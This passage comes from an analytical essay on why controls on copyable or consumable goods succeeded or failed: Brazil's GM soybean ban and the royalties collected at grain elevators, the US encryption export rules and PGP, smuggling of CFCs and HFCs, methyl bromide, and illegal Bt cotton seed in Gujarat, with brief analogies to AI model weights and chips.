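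Even so, the ban seems to have delayed adoption by several years in Brazil as a whole, though hardly at all in Rio Grande do Sul. In Argentina, where planting was legal, Roundup Ready varieties covered about 90% of the soybean crop within five years. Brazil's growers began planting them only a year or so later, yet Franke and colleagues put the modified share at 30% in 2001 and 66% in 2007, and IPS's *A Decade of Legal GM Soy in Brazil* gives 88.8% for 2012. Other differences between the two countries must explain some of the gap. European demand for unmodified beans gave certain Brazilian growers a reason to hold off, and seed bred for Argentina presumably suited the far south better than the tropical centre-west. But the ban also contributed to the lack of suitable seed, because Brazilian seed companies could not openly sell local varieties with the new gene until the law allowed it.

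Legalisation may also have encouraged more smuggling. Late in 2005, a state legislator reported a small company in Rio Grande do Sul for selling modified maize seed, apparently brought in from Argentina, according to Osava's *Brazil* (2005). In the sample that researchers bought, 27.5% of the seeds were modified, according to Massarani. A single case is weak evidence of a pattern, but people in the seed trade had just seen soybean growers break the law for years and receive a pardon.

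### Charging for copies at the grain elevator

Monsanto's soybeans were now legal in Brazil, but millions of tonnes of them were growing from seed that nobody had paid for. In the United States, the company charged farmers when they bought seed and made them sign away the right to save any. That could not work in Brazil, where farmers already had barns full of seed and the plant-variety law let them keep it for their own use.

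So the company went to the grain buyers. Farmers can multiply seed on their own, but they have to sell the harvest, and each growing region has only a limited number of mills and elevators (depots that collect and store grain) that will buy it. In 2004 Monsanto reached an agreement with the seed producers' association and the soybean crushers. The elevators deducted the royalty from what they paid farmers, passed it on, and kept a small share as compensation.

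Franke and colleagues describe the 2009 terms. A farmer who bought licensed seed paid R$0.43 a kilogram up front and showed proof of purchase at delivery. If he harvested more than 74 kilograms for each kilogram of seed, he owed a further 2% on the surplus. A farmer without proof could declare the beans as Roundup Ready and give up 2% of the crop. If he said they were conventional, the elevator could test a sample on the spot with a strip. If more than 5% of the load was modified, he paid 3% plus the cost of the test.

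The penalty is mild. On a 100-tonne load, an honest farmer gives up two tonnes and a caught liar gives up three, plus the test fee. A farmer who cared only about money would therefore lie if he thought the chance of a test was below about two in three, or somewhat lower once the fee is counted. The scheme could work only if elevators tested most of the loads that farmers declared conventional. Cheap test strips made that affordable, and elevators didn't need to test loads that farmers admitted were modified. In 2003, Brazil's farm federation had put the cost of testing the whole crop at $277 million. The federation had an interest in a large number, but its estimate was also for certifying every load under a rule that allowed no mixing at all.

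It is unclear how much growers evaded the royalties. Franke and colleagues thought the small number of mills left little room for evasion, but knew of no objective study. The company was confident enough to raise the rate to 7.5% when it launched its next soybean in 2013. According to Peschard and Randeria, who are sharply critical of the arrangement, the company had also kept collecting royalties on the first soybean for about two and a half years after the patent expired in 2010.

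Farmers fought Monsanto's charges for saved seed in court for a decade. In 2009 the rural union of Passo Fundo, which represents large growers in Rio Grande do Sul, brought a class action, and a federation of 350 local unions of small farmers and farm workers joined it. The unions argued that the plant-variety law entitled farmers to save seed and sell the crop as food without paying anyone. A judge agreed in 2012, holding that Monsanto had used up its rights when it licensed the seed producers, but the state's appeal court reversed that decision in 2014. On 9 October 2019 the Superior Court of Justice ruled unanimously for Monsanto, in a decision that applied to the whole country. Aguiar de Andrade (2019) explained in a law firm's note, *Agribusiness & Intellectual Property Client Alert*, that holders of patents on modified soybeans may charge for the use of saved seed regardless of what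 the plant-variety law allows. The article *STJ and Transgenic Seeds* argues that the decision contradicts Brazil's constitution.

Monsanto tried to arrange a similar scheme for the same seed in Argentina and failed. It had no patent there to enforce against the grain elevators, so it pursued shipments of Argentine soybeans in European ports, where it did have a patent, and kept its newer soybean off the Argentine market. A chokepoint was evidently not enough without a legal claim that the businesses there would respect.

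None of this restored the original restriction. The royalty made copying the seed cost money, but it didn't stop anyone from getting the seed. The environmental groups that had won the 1999 ban gained nothing from the royalty.

### The release of PGP

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The longer the key, the more possibilities an eavesdropper has to try, and each extra bit doubles the number. After the Second World War encryption was almost entirely a military technology, so the United States classed it as a munition, and exporters needed a licence for each customer. Under a deal struck in 1992 the government agreed to streamline approval for certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could break such a key in about a month, according to Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th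 Century and the 21st*. (Whitfield Diffie was one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first exchanging a key.)

By then a much stronger encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), by the programmer Philip Zimmermann, was already circulating. A notice about it appeared on 5 June 1991 on Peacenet, a network for political activists, and a few hours later on Usenet, a worldwide bulletin board, as Johnson recounts in *The Crypto Wars*. PGP was free, and its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed.

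Federal prosecutors spent three years investigating whether Zimmermann had illegally exported PGP. He maintained throughout that he had not put the program on the internet (IEEE, *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation*, 1996), and his lawyer said he "gave it to friends" (The Irish Times, *Zimmermann case dropped*). People had uploaded PGP only to American sites, but foreigners could download it from there. In January 1996 the prosecutors closed the case without bringing charges or giving a reason. By then PGP was available all over the world, so convicting Zimmermann might have deterred other programmers but could not have recalled the existing copies.

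The rules also faced challenges under the constitutional protection of speech. MIT Press printed PGP's source code, the form of a program that programmers write and read, as a book in a typeface chosen to be easy to scan, and the government did not object. In 1994 an engineer, Phil Karn, asked whether he could send abroad a textbook on cryptography and a floppy disk containing the code printed in it. The State Department cleared the book but restricted the disk. Karn sued and lost. Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption algorithm online, won in district court and then before an appeals panel in 1999. But the appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, then dropped the case as moot when the government relaxed its rules, so the courts never settled whether the controls on source code were constitutional.

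The Clinton administration eased the restrictions in stages, according to *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history from a think tank that favours strong encryption. In 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the milder rules for civilian goods. In 1998 it freed products with 56-bit keys. In September 1999 it announced that it would end most limits based on key length, and the new rules took effect in January 2000. Companies could then sell retail products of any strength to most foreign customers after a single government review. Sales to foreign governments and to countries under sanctions stayed restricted.

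PGP was only one reason for the retreat. A 1999 survey found more than 500 foreign companies, in nearly 70 countries, making or distributing encryption products that were on average as good as American ones. Most of these companies presumably did not depend on anything smuggled out of the United States. American software firms were losing sales to them, 258 members of the House of Representatives had put their names to a bill to loosen the rules, and Vice President Gore wanted Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign. As in Brazil, opponents of the control had become more numerous and better organised than its supporters.

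### What the export rules delayed

Diffie and Landau opposed the encryption controls, but they don't think the appearance of PGP made the controls futile right away. They write that the United States tried for fifty years to prevent the wide use of cryptography, and that the policy "succeeded for forty of those years".

Their explanation concerns ordinary commercial products. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed products it could export. It could build a version with strong encryption for Americans and a weaker one for everybody else, but two versions cost more, had to work with each other, and made it obvious to foreign customers that theirs was inferior. Users could not easily add good security afterwards, because designers have to build it in from the start. Many companies therefore sold weak encryption, or none, to everyone. The export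 rule thus limited security inside the United States, where the government had never had the votes to restrict encryption directly.

This mattered a great deal to the intelligence agencies. An interception system has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. An encrypted message stands out when few people encrypt, so the agency can store it and work on it later, but if everyone encrypts, even weakly, the system is overwhelmed. What one activist did with PGP therefore mattered much less to such an agency than whether every office computer came with encryption switched on.

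The controls did far less for the police. When the government had to defend its policy in public during the 1990s, it cited terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, who had every reason to seek out strong encryption and could easily find it. Alan Davidson of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which opposed the controls, told Congress that criminals and rogue governments already had the strongest encryption, while law-abiding people still lacked it in the mass-market products they used. He meant this as proof that the controls had failed, but it also fairly describes controls that kept strong encryption from the general public while failing to keep it from the people they were supposed to stop.

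It is harder to say how long the delay lasted. Apple and Google announced encryption by default on their phones only in 2014. Kehl and colleagues also describe FREAK and Logjam, two flaws found in 2015 that let an attacker force a modern connection to use the weak "export-grade" keys of the 1990s. Browsers and servers still contained code that supported those keys some fifteen years after anyone needed them. These flaws resulted directly from the export rules, but the rules mostly don't explain the late arrival of phone encryption, which companies had been free to offer since 2000. Diffie and Landau themselves mention two other obstacles, that encryption is difficult to build into communication systems and that it is useful only once nearly everybody has it. The controls probably explain much of the weakness of mass-market encryption in the 1990s, but rather little of its weakness afterward.

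### Where copying left something to control

Both governments lost control of the copies. Brazil could not recover the seed from farmers' barns, and American prosecutors could not remove PGP from foreign computers. Controls partly succeeded only at a later stage, when the good had to pass through a business that the government could identify and penalize. In Brazil that was the grain elevator that bought the beans, and in the United States it was the software company that wanted to sell abroad. PGP had no such company behind it at first, and farmers who traded seed with each other did not go through a business at all.

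The two goods differ most in how much evidence copying leaves. Soybeans grow once a year in open fields, and they are worth little to a farmer until he trucks tonnes of them to a buyer, who can test them for the gene. A file, whether it holds an encryption program or a model's weights, can be copied in minutes and kept on a drive in a desk drawer. Its owner has no harvest to bring to market, so Monsanto's scheme would have had nothing to test.

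The two goods also differ in where the first copy came from. The soybean was legal and cheap in Argentina, across a border close to Brazil's own soy-growing region, and the smuggling began there. Without Argentina, the seed would have had to come from much farther away, and the ban might have lasted some years longer, even in the south. PGP started out in the United States, the country trying to keep such programs in, so the encryption controls could fail without a legal neighbour. Foreign suppliers became important later, when they gave American companies an argument for changing the rules. A government that wants to restrict a copyable good can try to persuade its neighbours to adopt the same restriction. That might have helped Brazil a good deal, but it would not have stopped a programmer in the United States from giving a program to his friends.

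## Smuggled refrigerants and pesticides as goods that are used up

Car air conditioners slowly leak refrigerant, so their owners eventually have to buy more. A farmer can replant modified soybeans to grow next year's supply, but a garage that sells its smuggled gas has to order more. Each time, the smuggler has to find a factory that still makes the gas and get it across a border, which gives the authorities another chance to catch him. So the second premise, that some of the supply is beyond the reach of the control, should be weaker for goods that are used up. The history of refrigerants mostly supports this, although one very large illegal trade ran for about five years before anyone outside it noticed.

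### The American market in smuggled Freon

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosols and insulating foam. They destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase them out, and gave developing countries ten more years than rich ones. In its history *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group that does undercover work, blames this staggered timetable for much of the smuggling. The European Union ended most CFC production in 1995 and the United States in 1996, while China's output rose from 4,500 tonnes in 1986 to 44,000 in 1996.

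About 80 million vehicles on American roads in early 1997 were from before 1994, and their air conditioners used CFC-12, best known as Freon. Smugglers bought it abroad for as little as $2 a pound and sold it for up to ten times that, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Authorities Try to Put Freon Black Market on Ice*. The Minnesota Daily reported a black-market price of $13 to $20.

That tenfold difference is the smuggler's markup, not the price gap. The price gap was probably below 1, since dealers could still lawfully sell CFC-12 from existing stocks and officials complained that smuggled gas undercut those dealers. Attorney General Janet Reno warned garages to be suspicious of any price that seemed too good to be true.

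Tax was part of the reason people smuggled CFCs. The Department of Justice's *Miami Grand Jury Indicts Smugglers of Ozone-Depleting CFCs* (1994) links the black market to tighter supply and "substantial excise taxes", and smuggling seems to have peaked before the import ban began in January 1996. A consulting firm working for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that smugglers brought in 15 to 30 million pounds of CFC-12 (roughly 6,800 to 13,600 tonnes) in 1994 and 1995, and 5 to 10 million pounds in 1996 and 1997, according to the Department of Justice's *Texas Man Arrested for Smuggling Freon into U.S.* (1999).

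Those figures imply that smuggling fell by about two thirds. But in January 1997 officials estimated that illegal imports in 1996 alone were 20 million pounds or more, at least twice the top of the later range. The consultants also credited the fall to aggressive law enforcement, and their client helped enforce the law. A large drop is plausible, but its size is quite uncertain.

Many smugglers relied on false paperwork. Two Texas men admitted helping to bring in 1,200 cylinders from Russia on the understanding that the gas would go on to Mexico, according to the EPA's *Two Texas Men Admit to CFC Smuggling* (1998). It was trucked instead to Long Island, where it was worth about $720,000. In another case, prosecutors alleged that two men built six industrial refrigeration units that could each hold more than 2,500 pounds of CFC-12 but needed only three or four pounds to run, sent them to Venezuela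 for "refurbishing", and had them filled there. One of the two pleaded guilty to smuggling 75,000 pounds.

The EPA's *Texas Man Sentenced for Smuggling CFCs* (1997) describes an attempt to carry 60 pounds on a Greyhound bus, but at $20 a pound a serious business had to move tonnes, so the trade was concentrated. The leaflet *Black Market CFCs/HCFCs and You* reports that the president of a Florida distributor admitted illegally importing over 8 million pounds. If most of that came in 1994 and 1995, this one company accounted for between a quarter and half of the estimated total, and a single prosecution removed a good part of the supply.

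By June 1999 the government had convicted 88 defendants, who together received 48 years in prison and $68 million in fines and restitution. On average, each defendant received only six and a half months in prison but owed about $770,000, so the financial penalties may have deterred more people than prison did.

Demand was also shrinking every year, because newer cars didn't need CFC-12. Officials said that converting an old car to a safer refrigerant would cost up to $300. If a refill took three pounds at $20 a pound, conversion would cost as much as five refills, and plenty of owners would prefer to keep buying CFC-12 until they scrapped the car. Mahoney's *How much CFC-12 is actually left?* put demand in the late 1990s at 27 million pounds a year. The amount the consultants estimated for 1996 and 1997 would have covered between a tenth and a fifth of that.

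### Licences and factories

At first the Montreal Protocol did not require countries to license trade in CFCs, so customs officers often had little to check a shipment against. In September 1997 the member governments agreed to license both imports and exports by January 2000. Licences would let an exporting country tell the importing country what to expect, the two countries compare records, and officers at either end seize unlicensed shipments.

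Trade records can expose smuggling that customs officers missed. Between early 1999 and mid-2000, Nepal declared imports of 420 tonnes of CFCs, though it used only about 50 tonnes a year. EIA investigators found traders taking the gas, often by handcart, into India, where the import tax on CFCs was 54%, compared with 5% in Nepal.

Smugglers adjusted to the rules. In 1997 a Chinese trader told EIA investigators posing as buyers that the company could lower the purity of new CFC-12 so that it would pass as recycled gas, which faced looser controls. When investigators returned in 2005, China had introduced licences, which made the business harder but didn't end it. The company had used up its licences and offered to ship CFC-12 in packaging for HFC-134a, a legal replacement.

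*ODS Tracking* (Brack, Saunders and colleagues, 2006), a study that Chatham House and EIA prepared for the protocol's members, estimated the world's illegal CFC trade at 7,000 to 14,000 tonnes a year. The estimate for the mid-1990s had been up to 20,000. Both numbers are little better than informed guesses, and the later one assumes that smuggling equalled 10–20% of legitimate trade. The legal figures are firmer. World CFC production fell from about 160,000 tonnes in 1997 to 70,000 in 2004.

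Brack and colleagues attribute the decline of smuggling in the United States and Europe to better enforcement, tighter rules and falling demand. Smuggling then grew in developing countries, where the first limits on CFCs took effect in 1999. Smuggled CFCs may well have kept their share of a shrinking total.

The smugglers depended on legal factories, which were closing. An international fund paid China, by then the main source of illegal CFCs, to shut its plants by 2007 instead of 2010. After that, smugglers would need old stock or a secret factory. The closures seem to have worked for CFC-12, though not for a related gas, CFC-11. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents the decline in CFC-12 as evidence of a successful phase-out.

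### New CFC-11 in the air

CFC-11 went mainly into insulating foam. Countries had reported making almost none since 2006, and the treaty required all production to stop by 2010. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that the concentration in the air fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. Old foam keeps releasing the gas for decades, but the decline should speed up as the foam runs out of it.

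A rough calculation shows why this was suspicious. CFC-11 lasts about 57.5 years in the atmosphere on average, so about 4 of the roughly 230 parts per trillion disappear each year. If the concentration drops by only 1, new emissions must be replacing the other 3. Montzka and colleagues used a model that also tracked the mixing of air between hemispheres. They estimated emissions at 67 ± 3 gigagrams (thousand tonnes) a year in 2014–2016, up from 54 ± 3 in 2002–2012, an increase of 13 ± 5 gigagrams a year, or 25 ± 13%.

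Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere were one innocent explanation. They could have slowed the gas's destruction, and more detailed simulations suggested that this might account for as much as half of the apparent increase. It could not account for all of it, because the difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also grown by 50%, and the simulations reproduced a growing difference only when emissions rose. Old foam was an unlikely source of the extra emissions, because the fraction of gas it released each year would have had to double in 15 years.

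Another clue was that, after 2012, autumn readings of CFC-11 at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii began to rise and fall with industrial pollutants that eastern Asia emits in large quantities. The team concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

Other scientists then used measurements from stations closer to the source, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, and traced the emissions back using wind data. Emissions from eastern mainland China in 2014–2017 were about 7 gigagrams a year above their 2008–2012 level, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces, according to Nature Asia. That accounts for at least 40–60% of the global increase, and the scientists could not locate the rest from the station data.

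EIA's investigators asked 21 Chinese companies about their foam, and 18 confirmed that they used CFC-11. Environmental officials in Shandong had already warned in 2016 that the foam industry was using a large volume of the illegally made gas. Import and export licences did little to prevent this, because foam makers could buy CFC-11 that had never crossed a border.

China responded with inspections and a nationwide enforcement campaign. Between 2018 and 2019, global emissions fell by 18 ± 6 gigagrams, to 52 ± 10, close to their 2008–2012 average. Eastern China's emissions fell to 5.0 ± 1.0 gigagrams in 2019, which was 10 ± 3 below the 2014–2017 level.

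Enforcement most likely caused the fall in CFC-11 emissions, but some producers may have stopped before the first paper came out in May 2018. Emissions of two chemicals associated with making CFC-11 had begun to fall one to two years before emissions of CFC-11 itself. Chinese inspectors also found much less production than the air measurements implied.

Estimates of illegal CFC-11 production for 2013–2018 run from 25 to 100 gigagrams a year, and even the low figure is more than the estimated world trade in smuggled CFCs in the mid-1990s. Production must have exceeded the extra emissions, because most new CFC-11 stays in the foam at first. By 2020 the foam made with it held an extra 90 to 725 gigagrams, which will leak for decades. The control stopped most of the production, but years late.

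The legal exemption that still lets chemical companies use ozone-depleting substances as raw material for other products may now matter more than smuggling. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that the exemption was based on an assumption that only 0.5% would escape. They project losses of 3.6%, enough to delay the ozone layer's recovery by 6 to 11 years, according to IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*.

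### HFCs in the European Union

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs in many uses. They do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and since 2015 the European Union has limited how much companies may sell. The EU measures each company's quota by the warming the gas would cause. A tonne of R-404A, a common commercial refrigerant, counts as 3,922 tonnes of carbon dioxide against a quota, so smugglers have a particular reason to smuggle it.

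As the Union prepared to cut supply by 37% in 2018, HFC prices peaked at six to 13 times their 2015 level, and smuggling surged. An industry representative estimated in 2020 that one illegal shipment could earn €200,000, while the fine might be as low as €5,000. A smuggler who got one shipment through and paid that fine on nine others would still be €155,000 ahead, before counting the cost of the lost gas. EIA compared customs data with the quotas and found that the Union imported too much in 2018 to have stayed within its limit.

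In 2025 companies placed 2% less HFC on the European market than the rules allowed, according to *European HFC phase-out remains on track* (Everitt, 2026). That figure excludes smuggled gas. *Illegaler Handel* (Stuttgarter Nachrichten, 2026), a report on a seizure of 14 tonnes near Stuttgart in November, puts the black market's share of the F-gases (fluorinated gases, including HFCs) traded in the Union at more than 40%. That is a much higher share than Brack and colleagues thought typical for CFCs, and a 14-tonne seizure can't confirm it.

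Supply is easy to find. Journalismfund Europe's *The Online Market for Super-Pollutant Gases*, a cross-border investigation from November 2026, found many advertisements for HFCs on Alibaba, Facebook Marketplace and Made-in-China. Vendors were willing to ship to Europe without asking for the necessary documents. But we can't tell from advertisements how much anyone bought.

### Why seizures do not measure a market

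The amount seized equals the amount smuggled multiplied by the share that customs officers catch. If seizures double, smugglers may have doubled their trade, or customs may have hired more inspectors. In Thailand, seizures of ozone-depleting substances rose from about 7 tonnes in 2004 to about 88 tonnes in 2005. (Brack and colleagues give the second figure as 88,000 tonnes, evidently a mistake for kilograms.) Smuggling is unlikely to have grown twelvefold in a year, and we can't tell from seizures alone whether it grew at all.

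Officers usually catch a small share of what is smuggled. American agencies had seized 1.5 million pounds of CFCs by January 1997, at most about a tenth of what the consultants thought had come in.

Even the count of seizures is unreliable. For 2002 to early 2023, governments reported 559 cases, totaling about 1,781 tonnes, to the protocol's secretariat. EIA collected public reports for the same period and found 638 cases totaling 5,866 tonnes, about a seventh more cases but more than three times the weight. Governments report voluntarily, and some may leave out cases they have not fully proved. EIA's total averages about 280 tonnes a year, or 2–4% of the annual illegal CFC trade that Brack and colleagues estimated for the mid-2000s.

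### Methyl bromide, a restricted pesticide

The evidence on smuggled pesticides is even thinner. Farmers inject methyl bromide, a gas, into soil to kill pests, and exporters fumigate crops with it before shipping. The Montreal Protocol restricts it because it damages ozone. A grower who relies on it has to buy more for each treatment, just as a car owner has to buy more refrigerant.

World production for controlled uses fell from about 61,000 tonnes in 1997 to 24,000 in 2004. Brack and colleagues had collected only anecdotal evidence of illegal trade, from southern Africa and Central and South America. They had no tonnages, prices or survey of growers, so we can't tell whether smugglers replaced much of the lost supply or almost none of it.

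Two features make methyl bromide harder to police than CFC-11. The protocol exempts fumigation for quarantine and before shipment, so a dealer can buy the gas lawfully and divert it to a farm. The sea and burning vegetation also release methyl bromide, so a modest illegal source is much harder to detect in the air. The success with refrigerants may therefore not carry over to pesticides, even though both are used up.

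### Why the refrigerant controls did better

The controls on CFCs worked much better than those on soybeans and PGP, at least in cutting the quantity traded. This is partly because CFCs get used up, but that only created opportunities for enforcement, and governments still had to act on them.

The small number of producers probably helped most. CFCs come from chemical plants, which are hard to hide for long, so paying China to close its factories cut off smugglers in many countries at once. The illegal CFC-11 shows that some producers can still operate in secret, especially when they sell to customers nearby.

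Substitutes made strict enforcement bearable. Enforcing Brazil's soybean ban would have badly hurt its farmers, but switching to a legal refrigerant cost an American driver up to $300, and the driver could put it off while legal stocks lasted. But substitutes also let smugglers pass off banned goods as legal ones. In Malaysia, traders sold CFC-12 as HFC-134a because the legal gas fetched $90 a cylinder and CFC-12 only $40, so some buyers of the banned gas thought they were obeying the law.

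Licensing explains less of the early success. American smuggling fell in 1996 and 1997, before most countries had licensing rules, so prosecutions, the falling number of old cars and perhaps the legal stockpile must explain that drop. Licensing helped more in later years, when governments could check with each other about a shipment before it left. According to a count published for a 2019 enforcement award, these checks stopped more than 2,000 tonnes of illegal trade among 11 countries.

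Legitimate businesses also helped expose smuggling. In the 1990s a German company, Taifun, passed off Chinese CFCs as recycled gas from German military stocks. CFC-12 then cost $2 a kilogram in China and sold for $35 in Europe. A Belgian customer noticed Chinese markings on the cylinders, had the gas tested and found it too pure to be recycled. The customer told the authorities, who intercepted another 150 tonnes at Rotterdam.

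Independent measurement is the hardest of these advantages to reproduce elsewhere. CFC-11 escapes from foam and mixes through the atmosphere, so scientists in Hawaii could detect a trade that no government had reported, without inspecting a factory or asking permission. It still took them from 2012 to 2018 to be confident enough to publish. Customs officers can look for smuggled AI chips as they look for gas cylinders, but a chip running in a warehouse releases nothing that a distant observatory could detect.

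## Illegal cotton seed in India and the will to enforce

Hybrid cotton seed is harder for users to reproduce than Brazil's soybeans, which breed true, but easier than a cylinder of refrigerant. Farmers can save seed from a hybrid crop, but it grows into a poorer crop, and only someone with the right breeding plants can make more of the good seed. Officials could therefore stop an illegal hybrid by going after the seed producers and leaving millions of farmers alone. India had the law and a quick test for the gene, but the illegal seed spread anyway. Gujarat offers unusually good evidence on whether the authorities were unable or unwilling to stop the trade, a distinction the third premise does not make.

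### Parent lines, F1 and F2 seed

To make hybrid seed, a breeder crosses two inbred lines, each of which breeds true. Companies sell the seed from this cross, called F1 (for "first filial", the first generation of offspring). F1 plants are uniform and usually yield more than either parent. The seed they produce, called F2, is a genetic mixture, so the plants grown from it vary and yield less, and saving seed again makes the next crop worse.

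Some second-generation plants also lack the Bt gene. The hybrid that Navbharat Seeds sold in Gujarat got the gene from its male parent, so each F1 plant has one copy. When an F1 plant pollinates itself, about a quarter of its seeds inherit no copy, and the plants that grow from them have no Bt protection against bollworms.

Crossing cotton takes a lot of labour because the plant mostly pollinates itself. Workers have to strip the male parts from every flower bud on the female line and then apply the pollen. This takes about ten times the labour and five times the capital of ordinary cotton growing, according to *The Spread of Illegal Transgenic Cotton Varieties in India* (Ramaswami, Pray and Lalitha, 2011), the most detailed study of the illegal seed trade. Companies usually supply the parent seed to contract growers and buy back the crossed seed at a fixed price. In 2003–04 India had nearly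 55,000 acres of cotton seed plots, almost half of them in Gujarat.

One acre of seed plot yields 100 to 300 kilograms of F1 seed. At that time, a 450-gram packet sowed roughly an acre, so one acre of seed plot could supply about 200 to 700 acres of cotton. Inspectors looking for illegal F1 production would have had far less land to search than inspectors looking for the crop. The parent lines matter even more, because whoever holds them can make fresh F1 seed every year. Similarly, a thief with a model's weights has more than a customer with a batch of its outputs.

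### The order to burn the crop

Navbharat Seeds had registered its hybrid, Navbharat 151, with the Gujarat government as a conventional variety. After a tip, the environment ministry obtained a packet and had Delhi University test it for the gene. Two scientists then visited the fields in October 2001 and found that some had placards naming the variety, so the growers evidently weren't hiding it.

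On 18 October the Genetic Engineering Approval Committee ordered Gujarat to uproot the crop and burn it, along with any cotton and seed that farmers had already harvested. The order also covered the seed production plots and the company's breeding lines. Farmers were to receive compensation. Gujarat resisted, and the state's top environment official cited "practical difficulties" because farmers had already picked their cotton twice, according to the Press Information Bureau.

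The committee met again on 31 October and softened the order. Gujarat now had to buy the remaining cotton at the official support price, destroy the seed, store the fibre, and clear the fields once farmers had finished picking. It also had to keep farmers from planting the hybrid again, as either F1 or F2 seed. The committee told Andhra Pradesh, another large cotton state, to stop production of the hybrid's seed in two districts, where the hybrid was called Jay, Vijay and Digvijay. It asked the company for samples of the parent lines to establish the hybrid's identity, but did not repeat its demand to destroy those lines.

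In hindsight, the parent lines mattered much more than the crop. Burning the fields would have destroyed one season's cotton and angered several thousand people, but anyone with the parent lines could have replaced the seed by the next year.

The government barred Navbharat from the cotton seed business and prosecuted it. In 2002 the committee approved three Bt hybrids with the same gene as Navbharat 151. They came from Mahyco Monsanto Biotech (MMB), a joint venture between Mahyco and the American company Monsanto. Farmers could now buy Bt cotton legally, but area estimates from Ramaswami and colleagues show that for several years most didn't.

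| Year | Legal Bt cotton (million hectares) | Illegal Bt cotton (million hectares) | Illegal share of all Bt cotton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 57% |
| 2003 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 74% |
| 2004 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 62% |
| 2005 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 61% |
| 2006 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 31% |
| 2007 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 16% |

Illegal planting rose about fiftyfold in three years, after the government had shut the original supplier out of the business. The figures are rough, because the researchers pieced them together from seed-industry contacts, trade publications and newspapers, but the growth is too large to be explained by errors in the estimates.

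### What 160 growers paid and harvested

In April and May 2004, Ramaswami and colleagues surveyed 160 cotton growers in four districts of Gujarat. They picked four sub-districts at random in each district, two villages in each sub-district and five growers in each village. Nearly three quarters of the growers planted Bt cotton. Of those, 71% used only illegal seed, 13% only legal seed, and the rest both. The table gives averages per acre for the 2003–04 season.

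| Type of cotton | Seed cost (rupees) | Yield (kg) | Sprayings against bollworm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hybrid | 609 | 653 | 5.3 |
| Legal Bt hybrid | 1,489 | 999 | 4.2 |
| Illegal Bt, F1 | 1,148 | 1,148 | 3.2 |
| Illegal Bt, F2 | 492 | 734 | 2.7 |

(The two figures of 1,148 are a coincidence.) Illegal F1 seed cost 77% as much as legal seed and yielded at least as well. Even the F2 seed did better than an ordinary hybrid, cost less, and needed half as many sprayings against bollworm. Based on these numbers alone, a farmer would have had little reason to buy legal seed.

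The growers chose their own seed, so better farmers or better land could explain some of the gaps. Growers of legal Bt cotton irrigated more of their land and spent much more on fertiliser, which if anything should have favoured the legal hybrids. Ramaswami and colleagues report that the pattern held after they controlled for land quality, inputs and location. But the study covered only one season, and the underlying hybrids differed in more than the Bt gene, so the gene may explain only part of the gaps.

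They also asked growers what they would pay for a packet of seed the following season. For legal seed, interviewers first asked about the going price of 1,600 rupees, then asked anyone who refused about a random lower price between 1,000 and 1,500. For illegal F1 seed, they started with a random price between 900 and 1,500, then asked about 1,600 after a yes or 800 after a no. These answers only place each grower's valuation within a range, so the researchers estimated the average by assuming that valuations follow a bell curve whose centre depends on things like irrigation and farm size, and finding the curve that best fitted the answers.

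This gave an average of 778 rupees for legal seed and 3,050 for illegal seed. The second figure is unreliable. The interviewers never named a price above 1,600 rupees, and 101 of 157 growers accepted that price, so much of the curve is extrapolation. The researchers also acknowledge an anchoring problem. Growers knew 1,600 rupees as the price of legal seed, so some may have thought they were choosing between Navbharat's seed and Mahyco's. The average falls to 1,975 rupees if only each grower's first answer is used. A crude check that ignores differences between farmers gives a similar result. If 64% of growers value a packet above 1,600 rupees and 17% value it below 800, a bell curve fitted to those two points is centred near 2,100.

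The raw answers are more persuasive than these averages. At 1,600 rupees a packet, 64% of the growers said they would buy the illegal seed and 26% the legal seed. Interview answers can be unreliable, but these fit what the growers had already done. They had planted illegal seed on 43% of their cotton land and legal Bt seed on 12%.

### Could Gujarat have stopped it?

Herring thinks the authorities never had much chance of controlling the farmers' seed trade. Herring describes the trade as continuing an old tradition of experiment and as part of a rural capitalism that "defies surveillance and control of firms and states". A government official told Herring, "It is impossible to control something at this large a scale," and said that inspectors who went to the fields became targets for trying to take away a useful technology. Herring considers the outcome better for poor farmers than the official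 alternatives. But if neither law nor contract can protect a seed, Herring expects companies to turn eventually to genetic controls, such as the "terminator" technology that would make saved seed sterile.

Ramaswami and colleagues reply that this account overlooks how hybrid seed is made. A farmer who saves seed from a hybrid gets second-generation (F2) seed. But farmers in Gujarat were planting large amounts of illegal first-generation (F1) seed, which had to come from someone with parent lines, capital and skilled labour. In their fieldwork, the researchers found a loose network of seed companies, growers and sales agents, many of whom had once grown seed under contract for Navbharat. Farmers often said they had bought from "other growers", but these were usually a producer's agents. The researchers conclude that the authorities could have stopped the supply at any point between the seed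 plot and the sale.

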